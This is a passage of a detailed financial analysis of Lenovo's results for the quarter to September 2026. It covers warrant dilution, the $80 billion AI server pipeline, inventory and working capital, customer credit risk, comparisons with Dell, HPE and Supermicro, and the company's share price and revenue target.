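With only the warrants excluded, net profit would have risen about 160%, from about $488 million in the September quarter of 2025 to $1,266 million a year later. Lenovo reported growth of 166% in adjusted net income, which also excludes smaller items, so those items had little effect on the growth rate.

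### What the warrants could cost shareholders

The loss used no cash in the quarter, but if holders exercise their warrants, Lenovo must either issue shares for less than they are worth or pay the difference in cash. Shareholders would bear the cost either way. In August the company said it expected the revaluation to remain a non-cash item until March 2028, but that refers only to the accounting charge, not to the cost of settling the warrants.

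The 1.23 billion new shares would equal 9.9% of those now in issue, up from 9.3% on the original terms. Someone who owns 1% of Lenovo would be left with about 0.91%. Lenovo would receive $1.8 billion for the new shares, so existing shareholders would lose much less than 9% of the value of their holdings. At a share price of HK$16.35, Lenovo's existing shares are worth about HK$203 billion. Adding HK$14 billion from the warrant holders and dividing the total among all the shares gives HK$15.91 a share, a drop of 2.7%. At a starting price of HK$37.58, the drop would be 6.3%. Investors know about the warrants, so the market price may already include some of this cost.

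If Lenovo chose to settle every warrant in cash at HK$16.35, it would pay about $760 million more than it received from the holders. It could instead issue the shares and buy back the same number to prevent dilution, at much the same net cost. Lenovo listed share buy-backs among the uses of its 2033 bond.

Yang and other senior managers bought 43% of the warrants, so they would receive a large part of any gain. Unlike employees who receive free share awards, they paid for their warrants and could have lost the money. This gives them a reason to raise the share price, which was the aim set out in the 2024 circular. The profit measure Lenovo promotes leaves out what the warrants cost other shareholders when the share price rises.

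Excluding notional interest is harder to justify. An ordinary bond would have required cash interest, which Lenovo avoids by giving bondholders a chance to profit from its shares. The 2033 bond will add about $16 million of notional interest a quarter, which would bring the total to about $46 million, or 3% of the September quarter's adjusted net income. Leaving it out makes this kind of borrowing look free unless investors also count the shares Lenovo may have to issue.

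Adjusted earnings per share give a better idea of that cost. Lenovo's diluted figure, which allows for possible new shares, was 7.39 US cents in the June quarter, 17% less than the basic figure of 8.90 cents. The difference implies about 2.5 billion extra shares. Convertible bonds and staff awards alone added that many a year earlier, so the warrants probably had little effect on the diluted figure.

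The September quarter's adjusted net income was about 11.3 cents a share, based on the June quarter's average of 12.08 billion shares. It would be 10.2 cents if all the warrants became shares, and 9.1 cents if Alat also converted its bond. These lower figures exclude any return Lenovo might earn on the warrant holders' $1.8 billion and the benefit of not repaying Alat $2 billion in January 2028.

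## From orders to cash: the $80 billion pipeline, component supply and working capital

Lenovo put its AI server pipeline at $80 billion at the end of September 2026, about seven times the Server group's revenue for the quarter. The figure is an estimate of possible sales, and Yang Yuanqing has said he cannot promise that all of it will become actual sales. To fill the orders it does win, Lenovo has to buy expensive parts months before customers pay. Its inventory had reached $20.6 billion by the end of September, more than double that of a year earlier.

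### What the pipeline counts

A server sale begins as an opportunity, for example when a customer planning a data centre asks several makers for designs and prices. It becomes an order when the customer signs a contract, and signed orders that the maker has not yet delivered are its backlog. The maker usually records revenue only when the customer takes control of the equipment. In the June quarter, Lenovo booked 96% of its revenue at a single point in time like this, and the rest gradually.

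In its August filing, Lenovo described the pipeline as "spanning hyperscaler, AI Cloud and enterprise AI opportunities". It did not say how likely a sale must be, or by what date delivery must happen, for an opportunity to count. Lenovo used "backlog" for Services group projects in the same filing, so it probably chose "pipeline" for servers deliberately.

Much of the Chinese coverage, including 刘 and 李, used a stronger term, orders "in reserve" (储备), which readers could easily mistake for signed contracts. 凤凰网财经 called them potential orders and said they become revenue only after delivery. Yang's remarks support that reading. He told reporters that with more memory Lenovo could turn more potential demand into formal orders, as 张 reported, so at least part of the $80 billion is not under contract.

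Server makers' combined pipelines can also overstate demand across the industry. If an AI cloud provider asks three server makers to bid for a $1 billion project, all three can add $1 billion to their pipelines, but the customer will spend only $1 billion in total.

### From $21 billion to $80 billion in six months

Lenovo reported that the pipeline grew 157% in the June quarter to $54.0 billion, which implies about $21 billion at the end of March.

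| End of | AI server pipeline | Increase in the quarter | Server group revenue in the quarter | Pipeline as a multiple of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about $21bn | – | $5.6bn | 3.8 |
| June 2026 | $54bn | about $33bn | $8.5bn | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | $80bn | $26bn | $11.3bn | 7.1 |

The latest increase is 48%, though 李 quoted Yang as saying it was close to 58%. A 58% increase would require a June figure of about $51 billion. The yuan amounts 刘 gave, about 360 billion rising to 530 billion, work out to a 47% increase. The 58% is probably a slip by Yang or an error in 李's report.

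At the current pace, the $80 billion pipeline would take much longer to deliver than the seven quarters implied by total server revenue, because it covers only AI servers. Most of the Server group's revenue still comes from ordinary servers and storage. By the earlier estimate, GPU servers brought in between $2.4 billion and $3.1 billion in the September quarter. At that rate, Lenovo would need between six and a half and eight years to deliver the whole pipeline, and customers would want newer chips long before then.

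Lenovo's AI server sales will therefore have to grow severalfold, or much of the pipeline will never become revenue. Converting half of it over two years would require sales of $5 billion a quarter, roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times the estimated current level, and converting all of it would require $10 billion.

Timing matters because customers' plans may change. Winston Cheng, the finance chief, said investors worried that spending on AI infrastructure might peak around 2027, according to 刘. In a downturn, customers might drop projects tentatively planned for 2028, but they would probably go ahead with those whose building and power supply are ready.

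### Why Yang blames supply

Yang told reporters that supply, not demand, was holding back deliveries. 格隆汇 (2026), in *AI时代最稀缺的能力，是联想集团这种“不烧钱的增长”*, quoted him as saying that what Lenovo can do "depends on how many memory chips you have, how many GPUs". Server makers face the same memory shortage as PC makers.

One missing part can delay a whole machine. Suppose a GPU server contains $285,000 of parts, including $20,000 of memory. If the memory arrives a month late, the other $265,000 of parts sits in a warehouse, and Lenovo can't bill the customer.

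Lenovo's accounts are consistent with this explanation. Between March and June 2026, its stock of raw materials and half-built products rose 41% to $10.0 billion, while finished goods rose 25% to $5.2 billion. But parts also pile up when a company buys early to avoid price rises or when customers postpone deliveries, so the figures don't prove it. The Server group also had enough supply to add $2.8 billion of revenue in the September quarter.

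Yang said customers had told Lenovo that the companies using the computing had no idle servers. This evidence is second-hand but relevant, because idle machines would be an early sign of overbuilding. It is less useful for judging the pipeline, which depends on how much computing those companies will want in a year or two.

### One order from purchase to payment

Suppose an AI cloud provider orders 1,000 GPU servers at $315,000 each, and each server contains $285,000 of parts. Lenovo will receive $315 million for the order but must first buy $285 million of parts. The dates below assume the order moves at the average pace of Lenovo's whole business in the June quarter.

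1. The parts arrive on day 0, and the suppliers send their bills.
2. Lenovo holds the parts in stock, assembles and tests the servers, and delivers them on day 64. It books $315 million of revenue and sends its own bill.
3. Lenovo pays its suppliers on day 99.
4. The customer pays Lenovo on day 129.

Suppliers finance the parts for the first 99 days, and Lenovo must then fund the $285 million itself for 30 days. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that costs about $1.2 million, a small part of the $30 million gross profit on the order.

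AI data centre projects are slower than this. 格隆汇 put the usual delivery time at four to six months, and the time before Lenovo gets its money back at several months to a year. If delivery took 150 days and the other terms stayed the same, Lenovo would have to finance the parts for 116 days. The interest would rise to about $4.5 million, or 15% of the gross profit. More importantly, Lenovo would need the $285 million for almost four times as long and could not use it for other orders.

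### More days of stock

The averages in the example compare balances with sales and costs. At the end of June, Lenovo had $15.7 billion of inventory. Its cost of sales for the 91-day quarter was $22.5 billion, so the inventory was enough to last 64 days (15.7 ÷ 22.5 × 91). By the same method, customers owed Lenovo 65 days of revenue, and Lenovo owed its suppliers 99 days of costs.

The next table adds the September quarters of 2025 and 2026. The figures for stock and customer bills come from Lenovo's *2025/26 Interim Report* (2025) for 2025 and from 凤凰网财经 for 2026. The revenue and gross profit used in the calculation come from the summary by 联想控股.

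| | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | $8.6bn | $15.7bn | $20.6bn |
| Unpaid customer bills | $12.6bn | $19.3bn | $19.9bn |
| Days of stock | 46 | 64 | 75 |
| Days of customer bills | 57 | 65 | 60 |
| Days of supplier credit | – | 99 | 99 to 110 (estimate) |

Lenovo's inventory grew 139% over the year, while its cost of sales grew 47%. If inventory had grown at the same rate as cost of sales, Lenovo would have ended September with about $12.6 billion of inventory, $7.9 billion less than it had. Some of the difference reflects higher memory prices. 格隆汇 inferred that Lenovo had also bought memory and GPUs early for the second half of its fiscal year.

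Unpaid customer bills grew 57% over the year, only slightly faster than revenue. They rose by just $0.6 billion in the September quarter, even though quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Customers may have paid sooner or in advance, or Lenovo may have sold more of these bills to banks.

Supplier credit in September 2026 can be estimated from Lenovo's total liabilities, which rose by $7.3 billion during the quarter, or about $5.9 billion excluding the warrants and borrowing. If Lenovo owed all of that $5.9 billion increase to suppliers, they were giving it about 110 days of credit, and the gap between paying suppliers and collecting from customers shrank from 30 days to 25. If supplier credit stayed at 99 days, the gap grew to 36 days. Lenovo's working capital in September was therefore between $10 billion and $13 billion, compared with $10.6 billion in June and $7.0 billion in March.

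格隆汇 gives a longer gap of about 43 days for the September quarter, based on average balances. It may also have left out notes payable, which are written promises to pay suppliers on a set date. Leaving them out would have made the June gap 53 days instead of 30, so the 43-day figure is not good evidence that the gap has widened.

These figures leave out Lenovo's dealings with contract manufacturers, which it supplies with components and later buys finished products from. At the end of June, other companies, mainly these contractors, owed Lenovo $7.2 billion, while Lenovo owed $11.4 billion in a category made up mostly of debts to contractors. The difference of about $4.2 billion is further credit for Lenovo, equal to as much as 17 days of costs. This helps explain how a company with slim profits can carry so much stock.

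### Weaker cash flow over the half-year

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests in assets such as buildings and equipment. Lenovo's fell 28% to $1,990 million in the half-year from April to September, while adjusted net income rose 170%. Lenovo generated 82 cents of operating cash for every dollar of adjusted net income, down from about $3 a year earlier.

| Operating cash flow | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
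|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | $1,219m | $382m | down 69% |
| July to September | about $1,543m | $1,608m | up 4% |
| Half-year | $2,762m | $1,990m | down 28% |

The whole decline came in the June quarter. In those three months, inventory tied up $4.1 billion of cash, and unpaid customer bills and other receivables tied up $6.2 billion. Lenovo offset $8.8 billion of this by owing more to suppliers and others, and covered the remaining $1.5 billion or so with cash from its sales.

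In the September quarter Lenovo added another $4.8 billion of inventory and still generated more operating cash than a year earlier. 格隆汇 attributed the stronger cash flow to higher profits, supplier credit and customers' advance payments. After $409 million of capital spending, Lenovo had about $1.2 billion of that cash left, around $50 million more than a year earlier and up from only about $8 million in the June quarter.

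Lenovo's capital spending was only 1.4% of revenue, far below that of a large cloud company. But a server maker's growth consumes cash mainly through inventory and unpaid customer bills, which capital spending does not include. Lenovo's inventory alone rose by $12 billion in a year. These demands on cash weaken 格隆汇's argument that Lenovo had found a way to grow without burning cash because it builds data centre equipment for others instead of owning and running it. The strong quarter also has to be weighed against the weak one before it.

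Each extra $1 billion of quarterly revenue requires about $0.4 billion of working capital, based on inventory and unpaid customer bills in September and supplier credit in June. Raising AI server sales to $5 billion a quarter, enough to turn half the pipeline into revenue in two years, would therefore take roughly $1 billion. Lenovo could manage that, though slow projects would need more and advance payments from customers would reduce the amount.

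### Supplier credit, trade lines and factoring

Suppliers provide most of the money. At the end of June, Lenovo owed them $24.4 billion, up from $19.2 billion in March. The total included $5.7 billion of notes payable, up 46% in three months. At the September quarter's level of purchases, losing ten days of supplier credit would use up about $2.8 billion, nearly half of Lenovo's cash.

Banks support some of these purchases through trade lines, short-term credit that a company uses to pay suppliers or guarantee payment to them. By the end of June, Lenovo had used $7.8 billion, or 85%, of its $9.2 billion of trade lines, up from 68% of a smaller total in March. Its reported borrowing was $6.3 billion, nearly all of it bonds, so most of the $7.8 billion must appear elsewhere, probably among the notes payable or as guarantees. Adding the trade lines to the supplier debt could therefore count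 some of it twice.

Lenovo also gets cash early through factoring, which means selling customers' unpaid bills to a bank or finance company at a discount. At a rate of 6% a year, for example, a $100 million bill due in 90 days would bring in about $98.5 million at once. Factoring cost Lenovo $117 million in the June quarter, more than half of its finance costs.

That cost gives a rough idea of the value of the bills Lenovo sells. At 6% a year, $117 million a quarter would pay for about $7.8 billion of sold bills outstanding at any time. If those bills were still on its balance sheet, customers would appear to take 91 days to pay instead of 65. The 6% rate is an assumption, so the true amount could be well above or below $7.8 billion.

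Finance costs are highest relative to revenue in the Server group. The group incurred $105 million of them in the June quarter, up 76% from a year earlier. The Devices group incurred about the same amount on twice the revenue.

### The June 2026 bond and other borrowing

Lenovo raised $1,979 million from its June 2026 convertible bond and spent $660 million of it buying back $225 million in face value of an older convertible bond due in 2029. The price was far above face value because the older bond let holders convert it into shares at HK$8.67, far below the market price. That left about $1.3 billion for other uses. Lenovo's cash rose by $1.0 billion in the quarter, so it would have fallen without the new bond.

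At the end of September, Lenovo had $6.3 billion of cash and deposits and $5.8 billion of borrowing, according to 格隆汇, which called the debt structure very healthy. Less than 6% of the borrowing was short-term. In June, Lenovo had $5.7 billion of unused loan facilities. But borrowing made up only 8.3% of Lenovo's total liabilities, and its much larger debts to suppliers fall due within months.

Lenovo's next large repayment is due in January 2028, when it owes $600 million on ordinary bonds and, unless Alat chooses shares instead, $2 billion to Alat. Holders of the June 2026 bond can demand repayment in June 2030, three years before it matures. Cheng told reporters that Lenovo would widen its sources of funding as it grew, 李 reported.

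### Can the AI cloud providers pay?

Hyperscalers can pay for servers from the profits of their large existing businesses, but AI cloud providers usually borrow to buy GPUs and repay the loans from the fees they charge for computing. Many of these providers depend on a few big customers. If a big customer leaves, or lenders charge much higher interest, a provider may be unable to pay for servers it has already received.

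Lenovo's sales to such companies have grown very fast from a small base. Yang agreed that investors had reason to ask whether there were now too many of these providers, and he expected competition to eliminate some.

Around October, falling bond prices and rising borrowing costs put pressure on two of the best-known providers, CoreWeave and Nebius. Morgan Stanley found that Lenovo had little exposure to unpaid bills from either company, according to 格隆汇. The bank named Nscale, IREN and Sharon AI as Lenovo's customers and considered the risk from relying on a few buyers relatively low. Spreading sales across several providers protects Lenovo if one is badly run, but it helps less if GPU rental prices fall or lenders turn away from the whole industry, because several providers could then fail together.

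Cheng said insurance covered nearly 100% of the money customers owed Lenovo. He also described three arrangements for AI cloud providers:

- The customer pays in advance. On the $315 million order above, a 20% deposit would give Lenovo $63 million before it delivered anything.
- The customer pays on delivery, and ownership of the GPUs passes only after payment. If the money does not arrive, Lenovo still owns the GPUs and can sell them to someone else.
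- An outside finance company supplies the money, so Lenovo gets its cash while the lender waits for the customer to pay. This removes the risk from Lenovo unless it has guaranteed the loan.

These safeguards should limit the damage from a single failure, but insurers commonly leave sellers with part of each loss. If a customer failed while owing $500 million and the policy covered 90%, Lenovo would lose $50 million. Insurers can also refuse to cover new sales to a weakening customer, and a policy on unpaid bills normally would not cover parts bought for servers Lenovo had not yet delivered.

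More customers were paying late before the autumn. Overdue bills rose from $590 million in March (4.2% of customer bills) to $1,055 million in June (5.6%). Most of the increase was less than 30 days late, and bills more than 90 days late rose only from $121 million to $138 million. Lenovo had set aside $211 million for bad debts and wrote off just $5 million in the quarter. These figures cover all its customers, from PC distributors to cloud companies, so problems in the newer business may not show up in them.

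### If a large customer cancelled

Lenovo would lose little if a project in its pipeline were cancelled before being ordered, unless it had already bought parts for it. Its risk is greatest between buying the parts and delivering the servers.

Suppose the customer for the 1,000 servers cancelled at that point and Lenovo kept the 20% deposit. If Lenovo resold the $285 million of parts at a 10% discount, it would lose about $29 million, which the $63 million deposit would more than cover. At a 30% discount it would lose about $86 million, or about $23 million after the deposit. It would also have to pay its suppliers on time while it looked for another buyer.

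If an order were ten times as large and had no deposit, reselling the parts at a 30% discount would cost Lenovo $855 million, almost four fifths of the Server group's operating profit for the September quarter. Cheng described advance payment as a safeguard for AI cloud providers, and a hyperscaler might have enough bargaining power to refuse it.

If a customer cancels while parts are scarce, Lenovo could probably put the memory and many of the GPUs into other customers' servers. Custom circuit boards and racks would be harder to reuse. Customers are most likely to cancel when demand for AI computing is falling, which is also when the parts would sell for the least.

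### If memory prices fell

Lenovo does not publish how much of its inventory is memory. If memory made up a quarter of inventory in September, a 20% fall in memory prices would reduce the inventory's value by about $1.0 billion. Lenovo would not necessarily report a loss that large. Accounting rules require a company to write down inventory only when it expects to sell the finished product for less than its full cost, and some customers may already have agreed to higher prices.

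Lenovo set aside about $332 million for inventory write-downs in the half-year to September, up from about $79 million a year earlier, 凤凰网财经 reported. That was only 1.6% of its inventory at the end of September.

Price cuts could also cost Lenovo money on products it has already sold to distributors. Some of its sales carry price protection, a promise to compensate the buyer if Lenovo later lowers the price. If Lenovo cut a laptop's price by $50 while a distributor had 10,000 unsold units, it could owe the distributor $500,000. In June, Lenovo had set aside a combined $3.8 billion for price protection, volume discounts, rebates and returns.

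If memory became cheaper because supply improved, Lenovo could also finish more servers and would have less reason to buy parts early, and PC buyers might return. Going back to 46 days of stock would reduce inventory by about $8 billion at the September quarter's costs, but it would free less cash than that, because smaller purchases would also reduce the credit Lenovo gets from suppliers.

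## How the quarter compares with rivals and how investors read it

Dell, HPE and Supermicro, American companies that compete with Lenovo in servers, also reported results in November 2026. All three had grown quickly. Dell sells far more AI servers than Lenovo and earns a higher margin on its data centre equipment.

### Four server makers compared

The Dell figures in the table come from Dell Technologies (2026), and the Supermicro figures from secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). HPE's total revenue comes from Wheatley's *HPE's stock slides despite record revenue growth and upbeat forecast* (2026), its server revenue from LeMagIT's *Résultats financiers : le sursaut de HPE* (2026), and its server growth and gross margin from Faisal's *HPE Posts Its Fastest Revenue Growth on Record* (2026). A dash means these reports give no figure.

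| | Lenovo | Dell | HPE | Supermicro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 30 September | 30 October | 31 October | 30 September |
| Total revenue | $30.2bn, up 48% | $54.9bn, up 103% | $14.55bn, up 50% | $19.9bn, up about 300% |
| Data centre revenue | $11.3bn, up 178% (servers and storage) | $42.0bn, up 198% (servers, storage and networking) | $8.8bn, up 95% (servers only) | – |
| AI server sales | $2.4bn to $3.1bn (estimate), up more than 300% | $22.0bn, up 291% | – | – |
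| What counts as an AI server | Servers with GPUs | "AI-optimized servers", a separate sales line | – | – |
| AI orders | $80bn pipeline of possible sales | $132.3bn backlog of booked orders | – | – |
| Margin | 9.6%, operating, Server group | 17%, operating, infrastructure group | 38.0%, gross, whole company | 12.7%, gross, whole company |

Dell's AI server sales were seven to nine times Lenovo's estimated sales. Dell also took in $15.0 billion from traditional servers and networking equipment, more than Lenovo's whole Server group took in. Dell almost certainly earns more revenue from x86 servers than Lenovo does, although Lenovo may ship the most.

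The two companies' data centre businesses grew at similar rates. Lenovo's total revenue grew half as fast as Dell's because devices still bring in more than half of Lenovo's sales. Dell's infrastructure group made 91% of the profit from the company's two main businesses, up from 70% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026). Lenovo's server group made 35% of the combined profit of its business groups, so a fall in server spending would hurt Lenovo less than Dell.

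Lenovo did better than Dell in devices. Dell's PC business grew 3% and had an operating margin of about 5.5%, while Lenovo's Devices group grew 15% and had a margin of 7.1%. Part of the difference in growth comes from Lenovo's tablets and phones.

### Which figures are not comparable

Lenovo's $10.8 billion of AI-related revenue is not directly comparable to Dell's $22.0 billion, because most of Lenovo's total probably comes from PCs and phones. The estimate for Lenovo's GPU servers alone is a closer match. Both companies leave ordinary servers that customers buy for AI work out of their AI figures. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said that CPU servers for running AI models were the fastest-growing part of Dell's traditional server business and sold for about twice the price of a standard business server (杨, 2026, *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元*).

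HPE's results are easy to misread in the same way. Its Cloud & AI unit had revenue of $11.25 billion, according to *HPE CEO Antonio Neri On 'Amazing' Channel Performance, Accelerating 'Momentum' In 2027* (Burke, 2026), but the unit also sells ordinary servers. In Faisal's headline, AI server sales nearly doubled, but the 95% growth in the article is for all servers.

Dell's backlog is firmer than Lenovo's pipeline. It contains only booked orders, and Clarke said Dell checks that each customer has access to money, land and power. At its latest rate of AI server sales, Dell would need about a year and a half to deliver the backlog, compared with at least six and a half years for Lenovo's pipeline.

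Supermicro's 12.7% is also a gross margin, so it can't be compared directly with Lenovo's operating margin of 9.6%. Supermicro's net profit was 8% of revenue, so its operating margin was probably between 8% and 12.7%, close to Lenovo's. HPE's gross margin of 38.0% covers the whole company, including its networking business, and can't be compared with the margin on Lenovo's servers.

### How much of Dell's margin comes from storage

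Winston Cheng, Lenovo's finance chief, attributed most of the gap between Lenovo's 9.6% margin and the roughly 15% Dell's infrastructure group made in its previous quarter to Dell's much larger storage business, 李 reported. Five days later, Dell reported that the group's margin had risen to 17% in its latest quarter.

Storage explains less of the gap on these newer figures. It brought in $4.9 billion, or 12% of Dell's revenue. If the rest of Dell had earned Lenovo's 9.6% operating margin, storage would have needed a margin of about 72% to bring the group's operating profit to $7.1 billion, which is higher than the 60% to 70% gross margin Yang Yuanqing gave for storage. If storage had an operating margin of 30%, the rest of Dell would have earned about 15%, and storage would account for less than two points of the seven-point gap.

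Dell's own history supports this. A year earlier, storage made up about 28% of the group's revenue, yet the group's margin was only about 12%. The margin then rose while storage's share of revenue fell by more than half. David Kennedy, Dell's finance chief, credited the rise to operating expenses falling to 7% of revenue, the lowest in the company's history.

Differences in reporting probably explain some of the gap too. Dell includes support contracts for servers and storage in its infrastructure group, whereas Lenovo has a separate Services group, with a margin of 26%. Lenovo also charges finance costs to its Server group, while Dell measures operating profit before interest. Those costs took about 1.2 points off the Server group's margin in the June quarter.

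Rivals' results give mixed evidence on whether Lenovo's margin will hold as it sells more GPU servers. AI servers rose from about 40% to 52% of Dell's infrastructure revenue over the year, and its margin improved. But Supermicro's gross margin dropped from 17.5% to 12.7% in one quarter while its sales rose almost 80%.

### The shares on 19 November and afterwards

Lenovo published its results during the midday break in Hong Kong trading. Its shares dropped when the market reopened and were at one point down more than 13%, according to 中新经纬's *V观财报｜联想集团午后一度跌超13%，中期业绩净亏损超12亿美元* (2026). They recovered part of the loss and closed down 5.5% at HK$16.25. Fryba reported that the shares closed down more than 7%, but that article appeared about an hour before the market closed.

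Most of the prices in the table come from 凤凰网财经. The price before the results is calculated from the 5.5% fall.

| Date | Share price | Change since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | HK$8.92 | – |
| 18 September 2026, highest close of the year | HK$37.58 | up 321% |
| 18 November, day before the results | about HK$17.20 | up 93% |
| 19 November, lowest price | HK$14.92 | up 67% |
| 19 November, close | HK$16.25 | up 82% |
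| 20 November, close | HK$16.35 | up 83% |
| 23 November, afternoon | HK$17.59 | up 97% |

The timing suggests that the results caused the drop on 19 November, but which part of them did is less clear. Revenue beat the forecasts, but the net loss was far worse than the $38 million analysts had expected, mainly because of the warrants. Some investors may have sold when they saw the loss and others bought once they understood it, which would fit the partial recovery that afternoon. By 23 November the shares were above their price before the results.

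HPE's shares also fell after a record quarter. They had risen more than 17% on 23 November, before HPE released its results, in a rally that followed Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive. HPE then beat the revenue forecast by less than 1%, and its shares dropped more than 6% in after-hours trading, according to Wheatley.

### The fall since September

Lenovo's shares fell 57% between 18 September and 19 November. About 95% of that fall came before the company published its results, so nothing in them, including the net loss, can explain most of it.

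凤凰网财经 reported the fall without giving a cause. Omdia's October report of the steep drop in PC shipments could have worried shareholders, as could the financial pressure that month on the AI cloud providers CoreWeave and Nebius. The fears of a 2027 spending peak that Cheng mentioned may also have played a part. None of these is a confirmed cause, and the reports on Lenovo's results do not link the fall to any particular day's news.

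Lenovo's shares had more than quadrupled in under nine months, much faster than its sales or adjusted profit had grown. Buyers at the September price were counting on several more years of rising profit, so a modest loss of confidence could have lowered the price sharply.

### The case that demand will last

Yang argues that AI is moving from public services to private use. On results day he told reporters that people had found real uses for AI in programming, chat and making short dramas in China, and that the number of tokens processed was growing fast every month. But he also said, according to 李, that companies and individuals had barely begun to use AI on their own data. He therefore expects companies to keep building their own computing capacity.

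Lenovo's server revenue from enterprises and smaller firms tripled, which fits his argument, but higher prices probably account for some of the increase, and companies also buy servers for other reasons. Clarke attributed the similar boom in Dell's traditional servers partly to AI, but also to the replacement of old machines, stricter security requirements and the need to free up power and space in data centres.

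Lenovo may also face a disadvantage in this market. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Wheatley that HPE was "one of only two viable options" for enterprises that want to run Nvidia-based AI on their own premises. The other is presumably Dell, which would leave Lenovo out. Mueller was commenting on HPE's results and did not discuss Lenovo. Lenovo's enterprise sales are growing quickly, though mostly from ordinary servers.

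Dell's orders are the best evidence of demand. Dell booked $60.2 billion of AI server orders in the quarter and delivered $22.0 billion, so its backlog grew by about $38 billion. It also raised its forecast of AI server sales for the year from $74 billion to $78 billion. 杨 reported that Clarke expects demand to exceed supply by even more in 2027 than in 2026. Antonio Neri, HPE's chief executive, expects memory and other important parts to stay scarce until the end of 2028.

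Clarke, Neri and Yang all have products to sell, so their forecasts deserve less weight than the orders. However, customers can still delay or cancel their orders.

### The case for caution

Cheng acknowledged that the Server group had made substantial profits for only about three quarters and that investors cared most about whether those profits would last, 凤凰网财经 reported. Those quarters all fell in a period of scarce parts and rising prices, so it is not yet clear what the group earns in a normal market.

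Both sides can cite Lenovo's gross margin, which was 16.0% in the September quarter, up from 15.4% a year earlier but down from 16.5% in the June quarter. The half-point decline from June was worth about $150 million in gross profit. Higher memory costs could explain it, as Bloomberg's report of squeezed margins suggests, but so could a larger share of GPU servers in sales. Adjusted net income was only 4.5% of revenue, so Lenovo has little room to absorb a large increase in costs.

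Growth can also tie up cash. 凤凰网财经 listed rising inventory, weak half-year cash flow and the shrinking PC market among Lenovo's main risks. Supermicro had a similar cash problem on a larger scale. It made $1.6 billion of net profit in the quarter, but its operations used $434 million of cash. Dell generated $4.5 billion of operating cash, so fast growth in AI servers does not always drain a company's cash.

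A more basic doubt is whether customers will earn enough from AI to keep buying. Yang described a recent meeting with more than ten technology chiefs from Fortune 500 companies, who were encouraging staff to use AI and advised against rushing to measure the returns. That helps sales for now, but it also means some buyers have not yet had to show that their spending pays off, and finance departments may be less patient in a recession.

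Yang compared the situation to the internet around 2000, when a bubble burst but the technology kept spreading. Many makers of network equipment still lost a large part of their sales after 2000 because customers had bought too much. Lenovo also sells equipment, so its server revenue could fall for several years even if Yang is right about AI's long-term direction.

Supermicro's forecast suggests slower growth. It expects sales of $72 billion to $82 billion for the fiscal year to June 2027. After $19.9 billion in the first quarter, that leaves an average of $17.4 billion to $20.7 billion for each of the other three, about the same as in the first. The company may be cautious, or limited by the supply of parts.

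### What CLSA's forecast implies

On 20 November the Hong Kong broker CLSA raised its forecasts of Lenovo's adjusted net income by 11% for fiscal 2027 and 6% for fiscal 2028, 凤凰网财经 reported. But it cut its target price from HK$49.5 to HK$43.3, because it now values the shares at 15 times annual earnings instead of 18. A lower multiple usually means an analyst sees more risk or expects slower growth later.

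CLSA's target of HK$43.3, at 15 times earnings, implies annual earnings of about HK$2.89 a share. At that day's closing price of HK$16.35, investors were paying less than six times that amount. Lenovo's adjusted net income for April to September came to about HK$1.57 a share, so the company could reach CLSA's implied figure without increasing its profit in the second half of the year.

The market price therefore makes sense only if investors expect profits to fall, or demand a very large discount for the risk that they might. CLSA's target was more than two and a half times the market price. That is only one broker's view, but the gap shows how much the valuation depends on the years after 2027.

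### Testing the $100 billion target

Lenovo had revenue of $57.2 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, so it needs another $42.8 billion to reach $100 billion. That is an average of $21.4 billion a quarter, 29% less than its revenue in the September quarter.

The table tests the target under several assumptions. The second and third rows keep both Services group revenue and sales between the groups at their September-quarter levels.

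| Assumption for October 2026 to March 2027 | Average revenue per quarter | Revenue for the full year |
|---|---|---|
| Just enough to reach the target | $21.4bn | $100bn |
| Devices revenue falls by a third and server revenue returns to its June-quarter level | $21.6bn | $100bn |
| Devices revenue falls by a fifth and server revenue stays level | $26.7bn | $111bn |
| Every group repeats the September quarter | $30.2bn | $118bn |
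| Revenue grows 46% on a year earlier, as in the first half | $32.0bn | $121bn |

Lenovo would miss the target only if both of its large businesses shrank sharply at the same time, or if it could not get enough parts. IDC's forecast implies that PC spending will drop about 10% in the last quarter of 2026, which would not be nearly enough on its own to cause a miss.

Yang said that even if Lenovo sold fewer devices in the near term, higher average prices would keep revenue from falling. This happened in the Devices group in the September quarter. It may not happen again if IDC is right, but the $100 billion target does not depend on it.

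Lenovo could reach its target even if second-half revenue fell about 2% from a year earlier, and higher prices could take it past $100 billion even if it shipped fewer PCs than the year before. Reaching the target would therefore be weak evidence that demand for AI will last. Among its rivals, Dell raised its revenue forecast for the year from $192 billion to $202 billion in November, and HPE now expects growth of 27% to 35% in its next fiscal year instead of 13% to 17%.
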